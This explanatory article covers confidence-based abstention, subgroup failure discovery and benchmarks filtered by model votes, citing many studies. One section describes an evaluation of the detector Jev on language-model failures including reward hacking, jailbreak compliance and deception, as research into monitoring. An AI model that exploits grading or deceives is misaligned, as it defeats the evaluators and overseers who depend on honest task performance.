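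Jones and colleagues proved a more general version. For a broad class of margin distributions that includes bell curves, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more, and lowers it otherwise. Groups that start only slightly above 50% improve very slowly. For example, a group whose margins follow a bell curve centred on 0.25 starts at 60% accuracy, and the detector has to abstain on more than 98% of the group to reach 80%.

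Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that abstaining harmed group B. With the threshold at 1.0, the detector makes 31 errors in the group instead of 69, because it abstains on 62 of the 100 inputs. If a doctor handles those 62 well, the group is better off. The danger is that someone trusts the remaining answers more because the detector gave them high confidence, even though fewer than one in five is right.

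### Confidently wrong language models

Similar errors occur when language models answer factual questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medicine). For each model and question set, they trained on 700 questions, chose thresholds on 150 and tested on the remaining 150.

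One of their confidence measures was semantic entropy. They sampled ten further answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing and computed

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the ten answers with meaning k. If all ten agree, H is zero, which counts as maximum confidence. But a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. The Qwen model's answers to TriviaQA included many with an entropy of zero, some correct and some wrong, and no threshold on entropy can separate them.

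This can produce a minimum error rate even when the AUROC looks good. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. Fifty of the correct answers and 10 of the errors have zero entropy, the other 20 correct answers have medium entropy, and the other 20 errors have high entropy. The AUROC of confidence is 0.79. But even the strictest threshold accepts all 60 zero-entropy answers, 10 of which are wrong, so the error rate can't go below about 17%.

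Phillips and colleagues found such a floor when Ministral, the largest of the four models, answered the BioASQ questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811, yet the entropy-based measures could bring the error rate below 15% only if the model answered very few questions. Adding a probe lowered the floor. The probe uses the model's activations from just before the model starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be correct.

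The researchers tested whether each system met its target error rates. For each target from 5% to 30%, they chose the loosest threshold that kept the error rate on the 150 calibration questions at or below the target, then measured the gap between the target and the error rate on the test questions. The table shows the average gap for TriviaQA in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC: entropy | AUROC: probe | AUROC: both | Gap: entropy | Gap: probe | Gap: both |
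|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 21.5 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Ministral | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

For Gemma, entropy and the probe have the same AUROC, but entropy's average gap is almost three times as large as the probe's. For Qwen, combining the two gives the highest AUROC in the table and a larger gap than entropy alone.

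These comparisons are uncertain because the test sets are small. The AUROCs have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.045, and the 21.5-point gap has a standard error of 14.9 points. A gap can also mean that the error rate was safely below the target. When a system answered nothing, the researchers used its overall error rate instead, so a very large gap may come from a detector that refused everything.

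The probe didn't always help. On BioASQ, adding it to semantic entropy increased Qwen's average gap from 19.7 points to 38.9. On MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly, it didn't reliably help meet the targets.

None of these thresholds is certified. They were chosen with the uncorrected rule, which often exceeded its limit in Zhou and Wang's simulations. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 accepted answers with no errors, or 39% of a test set of 150.

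### Differences between failure types

Confidence can also be informative about some kinds of failure and misleading about others. Guo, Deng and colleagues (*Just Ask Jev*, 2026) evaluated Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. They collected outputs from five small language models on 44 benchmarks, with 7,193 items covering ten types of failure. On most benchmarks, they asked Jev a standard yes-or-no question about whether the failure had occurred. They counted an answer as "yes" if its probability p was at least 0.5 and used |p − 0.5| as confidence.

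The abstention analysis covers 10,097 judgements because some items appear in more than one version. Jev was right on 80.6% of all judgements, 93.1% of the more confident half and 99.4% of the most confident tenth. The AUROC of confidence varied widely by type of failure.

| Type of failure | What the model does | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the grading instead of doing the task | 0.878 |
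| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request | 0.846 |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief or serves a deceptive goal | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Gives a wrong answer confidently, or answers when it should abstain | 0.575 |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by gender or race, in line with a stereotype | 0.355 |
| All ten types pooled | | 0.780 |

For social bias, Jev's errors tended to have higher confidence than its correct judgements, and it was wrong on every item in the most confident tenth. An operator who kept only the most confident judgements would have done very well on average, but every judgement they kept about social bias would have been wrong.

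Guo and colleagues report no intervals for the figures by type, and the figure for social bias depends on few items. The four social bias benchmarks contain 199 items, of which 176 are positive. The published scores imply that Jev flagged 15 of the positives and none of the 23 negatives, so it answered "no" 184 times and was wrong in 161 of those cases. With so many wrong "no" answers, it is not very surprising that the most confident tenth are all wrong, even if confidence is uninformative.

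The top tenth is about 20 items. If they were independent, 20 errors in a row would put Jev's true accuracy on such items below 14% with 95% confidence. But 60 of the 199 items are 12 pairs of stories, each repeated five times, and Jev missed all 60. If the top tenth were four of these pairs, each repeated five times, the upper limit would be 53%.

The labels are also questionable. They come from another language model, and nobody compared them with human judgements. In one benchmark, the writer had to make clear which of two people was more competent, so most of the stories were bound to treat the two differently. Guo and colleagues think the standard question didn't describe what the labels measured. One reader checked some of the disagreements and attributed all 14 from the benchmarks of reference letters and biographies to errors by Jev, but none of the 12 from the repeated stories. The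 labels may therefore explain part of the low AUROC, though Jev also made real errors.

The pooled figure gives more weight to the types with many items. When all types count equally, accuracy rises from 72.4% on all items to 88.3% on the more confident half. Abstaining still helps on average, but less than in the pooled results.

### Can better confidence scores solve the problem?

Jones and colleagues expect that calibrating confidence scores better within each group would probably resolve the disparities. If a detector is calibrated within a group, its accuracy on the inputs it answers from that group equals its average confidence on them. Raising the threshold removes the inputs with the lowest confidence, so neither the average confidence nor the accuracy can fall.

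*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstaining improves performance in every group if group membership gives no further information about the label once the detector's learned features are known. It also proposes a way to train detectors towards this condition and tests it on four datasets, including CelebA, CivilComments and chest X-rays. This is the best evidence that better confidence scores can make abstention help every group.

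A detector can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on individual benchmarks. With all benchmarks pooled, Jev's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.047. Within a typical benchmark, the difference was 0.168, whereas a perfectly calibrated detector would show a difference of about 0.074 by chance.

Calibration also can't protect a group that the detector can't recognise. Suppose 1,000 patients have no chest drain, 50 of them have effusion, and the detector gives all 1,000 a score of 0.05. It is calibrated and 95% accurate for patients without a drain, but it misses all 50 who need treatment, each with a confidence of 0.95 that they have no effusion. To be calibrated on those 50, it would have to give each of them a score of 1, which amounts to already knowing the diagnosis.

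Even when a model is well calibrated, abstaining can mean withholding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The share of correct answers withheld is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the studies the paper reviews, AUROCs for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. A group with less informative confidence scores would therefore get far fewer answers at the same error rate.

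Jones and colleagues found that the most promising remedy was training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest average loss in any group instead of the average over all inputs. When group DRO gave the groups similar accuracy before any abstention, raising the threshold improved their accuracy at about the same rate. This fits the paper's theory, since group DRO keeps the worst group's accuracy well above 50%. However, it requires knowing the relevant groups in advance and labelling every training example with its group.

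### Can separate thresholds solve it?

Giving group B in the example its own confidence threshold wouldn't help, because every increase in the threshold makes the group's remaining answers worse. The operator could instead abstain on the whole group, or change the group's threshold for turning a score into "yes" or "no". Both require recognising the group when an input arrives. A hospital can set a different threshold for patients without a drain, but not for patients with undiagnosed effusion, because it doesn't know who they are.

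Changing the decision threshold can help when a detector ranks inputs well but its scores in a group are too low. Guo and colleagues measured the effect with F1, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With a threshold of 0.5, Jev's median F1 was 0.706 over 31 benchmarks. Fitting a threshold to ten labelled items from each benchmark raised the median to 0.793.

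Most of the gain came from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked the items well but rarely flagged any. On those four, a threshold fitted to half of the items raised F1 by a median of 0.37 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.82). On the eight benchmarks with the most reliable labels, the median change was 0.008 (interval −0.043 to 0.044), and a threshold fitted to just ten items lowered F1 by 0.025.

For social bias, fitted thresholds were no better than flagging everything. On the reference letters, F1 rose from 0.125 to 0.817, compared with 0.822 for flagging every letter. On the workplace scenes, it rose from 0.318 to 0.880, compared with 0.914 for flagging every scene. These benchmarks have only 13 and 7 negatives, so they provide little evidence of how well a threshold could separate the two classes.

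A larger test with human labels also shows the limits of separate thresholds. Guo and colleagues compared Jev with an existing automatic scorer on 491 answers that GPT-3.5 gave to harmful requests. They measured each scorer's agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Jev scored 0.668 and the existing scorer 0.790, a difference of 0.121 with a 95% interval of 0.034 to 0.205. Even the best threshold for these answers, chosen using the human labels, raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688.

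## Experiments that search for failing subgroups

Group DRO and separate thresholds both require a list of groups. Often no such list exists, because the records omit the property that defines the relevant group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) identified one such unlabeled group in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays.

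### A subgroup found by reading errors

The detector was for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the usual treatment for the condition. The collection had no labels for drains, so the radiologist added them to the test set. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly describes patients who had already been treated. Untreated patients are in far more danger, because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment.

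The radiologist found this subgroup by looking at errors, so chance may have widened the gap. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, a detector of the same design, tested on other X-rays, also did poorly on collapsed lungs without a chest tube and notably better on those with one. Cases without a chest tube need not be hard to detect, however. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two detectors whose developers excluded all images with chest tubes, and both had an AUROC above 0.94, though on different images.

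Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether software could have found the group. They clustered the pneumothorax cases by the detector's internal activations and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference a reviewer would probably notice.

The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The AUROC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.91 overall, but the clusters barely separated the disease, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. The AUROC for the disease was low partly because only 60% of the degenerative cases were labeled abnormal.

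### Two ways to automate the search

When a dataset has recorded attributes, software can search through combinations of them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, score each combination, such as "long message and written in French", by

score = α(r − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1)

where r is the slice's error rate divided by the overall error rate, n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number in the slice. The weight α sets the importance of a high error rate relative to a large slice. The 50 hospital messages from the first section have an error rate of 40%, compared with 2% for all 1,000 messages, so r and n/|S| are both 20. With α = 0.95, the value in most of the paper's experiments, their score is 17.1. With α = 0.5 it would be zero, the highest score possible at that setting, because r can never exceed n/|S|. The search returns only positive scores, so α has to be above 0.5.

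The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but the software can skip most of them. Adding a condition to a slice never increases its size or its number of errors. If a slice of 20 French messages is too small to consider, so is every narrower slice of French messages. Similar reasoning gives an upper limit on the score of all narrower slices, so the search can skip those whose limit is too low and still find the highest-scoring slices exactly. On census data with 2.5 million rows, SliceLine evaluated 12,021 combinations of two conditions and 27,288 combinations of three.

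Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely, partly because SliceLine ignores slices smaller than 32 inputs or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. This is reasonable for the census data, where the smallest slice has more than 24,000 rows, but much less reassuring for a small test set. If the true error rate were 10% everywhere, the worst of 1,000 separate slices of 32 inputs would still show a rate of about 30%.

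Images and free text often have no recorded attributes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, cluster learned representations instead:

1. Convert each input to a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a model such as CLIP that gives similar embeddings to images and their captions.
2. Group inputs that have similar embeddings, true labels and predictions.
3. Average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average for the group's most common class, and return the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

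The second step fits a mixture model by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where j is a slice, zᵢ is the embedding of input i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the detector's prediction. Raising γ gives more weight to grouping inputs by type of error and less to grouping them by appearance.

Using the detector's own activations instead of CLIP can hide a failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make neural networks ignore variation irrelevant to the task, so inputs that differ in such ways may end up in the same cluster. When Eyuboglu and colleagues searched for planted slices in ordinary photographs, their precision was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the classifier's activations than with CLIP. The gap was much smaller for failures caused by a shortcut,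 probably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it.

### Tests with planted failures

To measure how often a search succeeds, researchers need to know in advance which slices the model fails on. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had at least one slice where the model did badly because examples were rare, labels were often wrong or training had encouraged a shortcut. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the slices, and earlier methods identified at most 23%. For photographs, Domino's top description of the slice was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

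Even these results may overstate how well the methods would work in real audits. The evaluation compared every slice that a method returned with the planted one and scored the best match. An auditor wouldn't know the failing slice in advance and would have to work out which returned slice was real. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give a false sense of security when a model fails on slices that the tool misses.

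In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted one to three failures in each model by mislabelling particular kinds of training images. They then ran four search methods, including their own, PlaneSpot, which clusters images using a two-dimensional map of the model's activations and the model's confidence. The table shows the average share of planted failures that each method found.

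| Method | Computer-drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though the criterion for success was looser. For shapes, a planted failure counted as found if the returned slices covered at least 80% of it, counting only slices in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that failure. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The methods generally found fewer failures when a model had several of them or when the failing group was more specific, such as "elephants with people" rather than "zebras". With shapes, a common mistake was merging two failures into one slice.

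The planted failures were also unusually severe. On shapes, the models were right about 99% of the time outside the failing groups and almost never inside them. Smaller differences would presumably be harder to find.

Konforti and colleagues report that *CB-SLICE* recovers known biases better than Domino and other earlier methods. They note that some of the slices it finds reflect noise, so they rank slices partly by how similar their members are.

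### Turning a slice into a claim

If the examples in a slice resemble each other, that is weak evidence that the model fails on the whole group they come from. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% produces a slice that is easy to describe and has an error rate of 100%, although the model is right on most images that fit the description.

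In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people draw the wrong conclusion. They showed 15 computer science students slices from Domino, slices from PlaneSpot and random samples of errors, with up to 20 images in each. The students wrote 180 descriptions of groups they thought an object detector did badly on. The researchers found enough matching images to test 136 of these descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

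By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions from the two search methods. Three students saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of the slices.

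### A failing group made of positive predictions

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied a clustering method to a detector of enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The detector's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups the method found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray. They conclude that the method exposes gaps that ordinary subgroup analysis misses.

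The detector's positive predictions are about as reliable in the worst group as in the whole test set, so the group's low accuracy is less worrying than it looks. The clustering used the detector's predictions as well as image features, and the detector called almost every image in this group positive (its TPR and FPR were both 98%). Its 61% accuracy there is therefore roughly the share of the group's images that really show an enlarged heart. For the whole test set, the published accuracy, TPR and FPR imply that about 58% of the detector's positive predictions are correct.

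The AUROC of 0.67 in this group is also hard to interpret, because selecting inputs with similar scores tends to lower the AUROC even when a detector is perfectly calibrated. Other groups may be more informative. One with somewhat low accuracy, 76%, contained many patients with pacemakers, a property that a hospital could record and test on new patients.

One way to avoid such artefacts is to search only attributes that don't depend on the detector, and then test the results on separate data. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) does this for AUROC. A pair in which the negative ranks above the positive is a "subgroup" with an AUROC of zero, so the search can favour larger and more balanced groups. *SubROC* then compares each group's AUROC on new data with that of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and share of positives, and corrects for the number of groups tested.

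### The JANUS audit

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how often an audit of this kind reports false patterns and how often it misses real ones. Their procedure, JANUS, begins with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. The auditor must fix the rule for choosing these properties before looking at the errors. The procedure then works as follows:

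1. Split the inputs into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. On the discovery set, subtract the error rate of inputs without each property from the error rate of inputs with it. The result is the property's lift.
3. Create decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels among the inputs. A decoy has the same number of yes labels as the original but no real connection to the errors.
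4. Use the decoys to choose a threshold for the size of the lift, and select the properties that reach it.
5. Confirm a selected property if its lift on the holdout set has the same sign and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough inputs on both sides.

For a threshold τ, the estimated share of false selections is

(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of each that reach the threshold. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, each decoy above the threshold counts as 0.05 false selections. If six properties pass, up to 12 decoys may pass too.

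Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task they had designed to contain a strong pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, had to find a renewal code in a document full of tables. In half of the 160 questions, one lookup led from a project to its code. The other half required three lookups, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model got 58 questions wrong. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the one-lookup questions. In one example it returned the vendor's identifier, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

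With 80 questions in each set, JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift in discovery | Lift in holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
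| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five rows describe essentially one pattern. Among questions with long chains, the error rate was 65% overall, 62.5% with similar names and 57.5% with running text. JANUS still confirmed these combinations because it compared them with all other questions, most of which had short chains. A combination can therefore be confirmed even if some parts of it don't make the task harder.

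The other two audits used public benchmarks with no known pattern. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 59 of 115 on the shorter documents in LongBench v2. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none. On the same answers, SliceLine reported groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2.

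SliceLine's groups could still be real, because it searched combinations of properties, and some of these included properties that JANUS had excluded for having too few inputs on one side. But a separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows that a large difference can be misleading. Questions whose documents were dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set. Of the 20 properties with a lift of at least 10 points in discovery, this was the only one that stood out clearly from the decoys.

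### False reports and missed patterns

To count false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors among the inputs 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. They then ran JANUS and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, both with a 10% limit and the same holdout check. The table shows how often each selected at least one property in discovery and how often it then confirmed one.

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg: selected | Benjamini–Hochberg: confirmed | JANUS: selected | JANUS: confirmed |
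|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup task | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS does worst on LongBench v2 because there are 41 properties and only 100 decoys. Each decoy counts as 0.41 false selections, so a single property can pass only by beating every decoy. If nothing affects the errors and all 141 lifts are equally likely to be the largest, a real property will have the largest lift 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. The simulated rate is fairly close, at 23%, and ties and overlapping properties can lower it. In a similar simulation, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced false selections from 22.6% to 9.8% and false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%.

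On the real answers, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties as JANUS on the lookup task and none on the benchmarks. Since it also produced fewer false reports, it is the better choice for a fixed list of yes/no properties like these. The holdout check cut false reports by more than half with either method.

The audits' more serious weakness is that they miss real patterns. Repantis and colleagues simulated a property that occurs in half of the inputs and raises the error rate from 40% by a chosen amount, then counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

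| Simulated audit | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup task (160 inputs) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue (150 inputs) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115 inputs) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

With the LongBench v2 settings, JANUS had a 3.8% chance of confirming a real difference of 15 points. When there was no pattern, it had an 8.5% chance of confirming a false one. The strong result on the lookup task was possible only because long chains raised the error rate by nearly 60 points.

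### What an empty search rules out

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that one of the seven MuSiQue properties raises the error rate by 15 points and a 50% chance that none has any effect. JANUS would miss the 15-point effect about 90% of the time, and if there were no effects, it would confirm none of the properties about 97% of the time. If JANUS confirms none of them, the auditor should therefore still think there is about a 48% chance of the 15-point effect. If the suspected effect were 37 points instead, the same result would lower its probability from 50% to about 17%.

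More data would help only with lifts above the 10-point minimum. A property with a true lift of exactly 10 points passes the holdout check about half the time regardless of sample size, and one with a smaller lift passes less often as the sample grows. An auditor who cares about a 5-point lift needs both a lower minimum and a larger sample.

To certify that no listed property matters much, an auditor needs an upper limit on each difference in error rate. Failing to find a difference is not enough. Suppose a property splits the 150 MuSiQue questions in half and both halves have an error rate of 44%. The 95% interval for the difference still extends about 16 percentage points in each direction, or 22 points with a Bonferroni correction for seven properties. Narrowing the corrected interval to 5 points in each direction would take about 2,900 questions, or about 15,000 if only 5% of the questions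 had the property. Even then, the certificate would cover only the seven listed properties. For example, an auditor who had never thought of chest drains could certify a pneumothorax detector on age, sex and race without learning that it often misses the condition in untreated patients, who have no drain.

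## Re-analyses of benchmarks filtered to hard questions by models

Builders of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often select questions using the errors of several models, whereas an auditor searching for failing subgroups uses one detector's errors. When leading models answer nearly every question correctly, the builders remove the questions that a chosen set of models gets right. The remaining questions form a score-selected slice, so a low score may reflect how the builders chose the questions as well as how good the tested model is.

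### Filtering with one model

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies AFLite, an algorithm meant to remove questions that contain accidental clues. One of its test cases is SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that read only the second sentence was right 72% of the time, about twice as often as guessing.

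AFLite works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, then use it to compute an embedding of each remaining question.
2. Split the questions at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the answers in the other.
3. Compute each question's predictability, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable questions, as long as their predictability is above a set limit. Repeat from step 2 until few questions exceed the limit or the set has shrunk to a target size.

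Using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to filter SNLI with the AFLite algorithm lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample of the same size. Accuracy from the second sentence of each pair alone fell to 48.5%, so AFLite removed many of the clues that give away the answer without the first sentence. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove some questions that are genuinely easy.

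### Filtering by vote

Other benchmark builders use several models to filter out easy questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, started from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They gave it to eight small models and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then added questions from other sources, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and asked experts to remove faulty questions.

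Four of the eight models were versions of Meta's Llama 2. Any question that all four missed was certain to pass the filter, because at most four models could then get it right.

Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) describes 148 programming tasks chosen from the 1,140 in BigCodeBench. Each task had to resemble questions that programmers ask online, require more than two code libraries and have a long solution. Fewer than half of the models on the benchmark's public leaderboard could solve any given task.

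A panel of models can also guide people as they write new questions. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests language models as detectors of grammatical errors in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote the sentences, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five named models judged it wrongly.

### Eighteen filters, four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the results depend on the model that does the filtering. They trained 18 models on unfiltered training data from four datasets, two about relations between sentences and two about everyday reasoning. They then used each model in turn to filter the test questions with AFLite, and scored all 18 on the questions that remained.

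Stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all models. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that Jones and colleagues also used, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%; guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models changed from one filter to the next. When the filter and the scored model came from the same pretrained model, the scored model usually fell several places and never rose. The best models could only fall, but chance alone would have moved some middle-ranked models up. The filter and the scored model were separately trained copies, so the drop in rank didn't come from scoring the same answers that were used to select the questions.

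Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and a few lucky answers change the order. On the hardest version of MultiNLI, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%. A larger test would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't remove a bias against models related to the one that filtered the questions.

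The filters also tended to select sentence pairs with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each pair, and they agreed less on the pairs kept by stronger filters. Such pairs may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Comparing models' accuracy on these pairs gives the most weight to the least certain labels, so Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and testing whether models can predict how people's labels are distributed.

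They found similar signs in ANLI, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa was the target in the second and third rounds. Its accuracy on those questions was well below chance, so the score can't measure RoBERTa's ability.

### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

If a benchmark's builders use a panel of one model and keep only the questions it gets wrong, that model scores zero. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves more generally that, for a panel of any size, a member's own vote can never raise its score on the kept questions, provided that the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

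Suppose models A, B, C and D each answer four questions, and a question stays only if fewer than half of the models, meaning at most one, get it right. The last column of the table shows what happens if an outside model, E, replaces A.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Stays if A votes | Stays if E votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | yes | yes |
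| 2 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no | no |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | no | yes |

When the panel includes A, questions 1 and 3 stay, and A scores 50% on them. When E replaces A, questions 1 and 4 stay, and A scores 100%. Exactly one of B, C and D gets question 3 right, and the same is true of question 4, so the fourth model's answer determines whether each question stays. A gets question 3 wrong, which keeps it in the set, and gets question 4 right, which removes it.

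E also scores lower on questions filtered by its own votes (50%) than on questions filtered by A's (100%). Both models get three of the four original questions right, but whichever one votes looks worse, just as either of two equally good detectors looks worse on its own uncertain band.

The general proof follows the example. Replacing A with E affects a question only if one more correct answer would remove it and A and E disagree about it. Let c be the number of questions that stay in both cases, and r the number of those that A gets right. Let e be the number that stay only if A votes, and l the number that stay only if E votes. A must get all e questions wrong, since a correct answer would have removed them, and all l questions right. A's score is therefore r/(c + e) with its own vote and (r + l)/(c + l) with E's, and

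r/(c + e) ≤ r/c ≤ (r + l)/(c + l)

The first inequality holds because adding wrong answers can't raise a score, and the second because adding right answers can't lower it. If the two filtered versions share no questions and each keeps at least one, A scores 0% on the version filtered with its own vote and 100% on the version filtered with E's.

The proof applies to anything that evaluators mark right or wrong, including a detector with a fixed threshold. It doesn't show how much a member loses, which depends on how often a single vote is decisive.

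### How much a vote costs

Li measured the loss using stored answers to BigCodeBench and MMLU. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and applied the published voting rules. Li then replaced a panel member with an outside model and recorded the member's score on the new set of questions. For comparison, Li had the outside model replace a different member instead. The difference between the first member's two scores is how much its own vote lowers its score.

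| Benchmark | Models on the panel | Cost of own vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 |

The penalty for a vote is smaller on large panels because the vote is rarely decisive. Suppose the number of correct answers among the other n − 1 members is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. One more correct answer then decides the question one time in n. On BigCodeBench, the penalty did fall roughly in inverse proportion to panel size, and the product of the two stayed between 32 and 38 for all panels from 4 to 96 models. On MMLU, the penalty fell more slowly, and the product rose from 39 with 4 models to 66 with 64.

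These figures are relevant to a result from BigCodeBench-Hard, where GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4 scored low on the hard tasks. Hugging Face suggests that they may have over-fitted to the easy ones. The models' own votes on which tasks were hard may also have lowered their scores, but probably not by much, since the leaderboard had 96 models and a vote on a panel of that size lowers a model's score by about 0.4 points.

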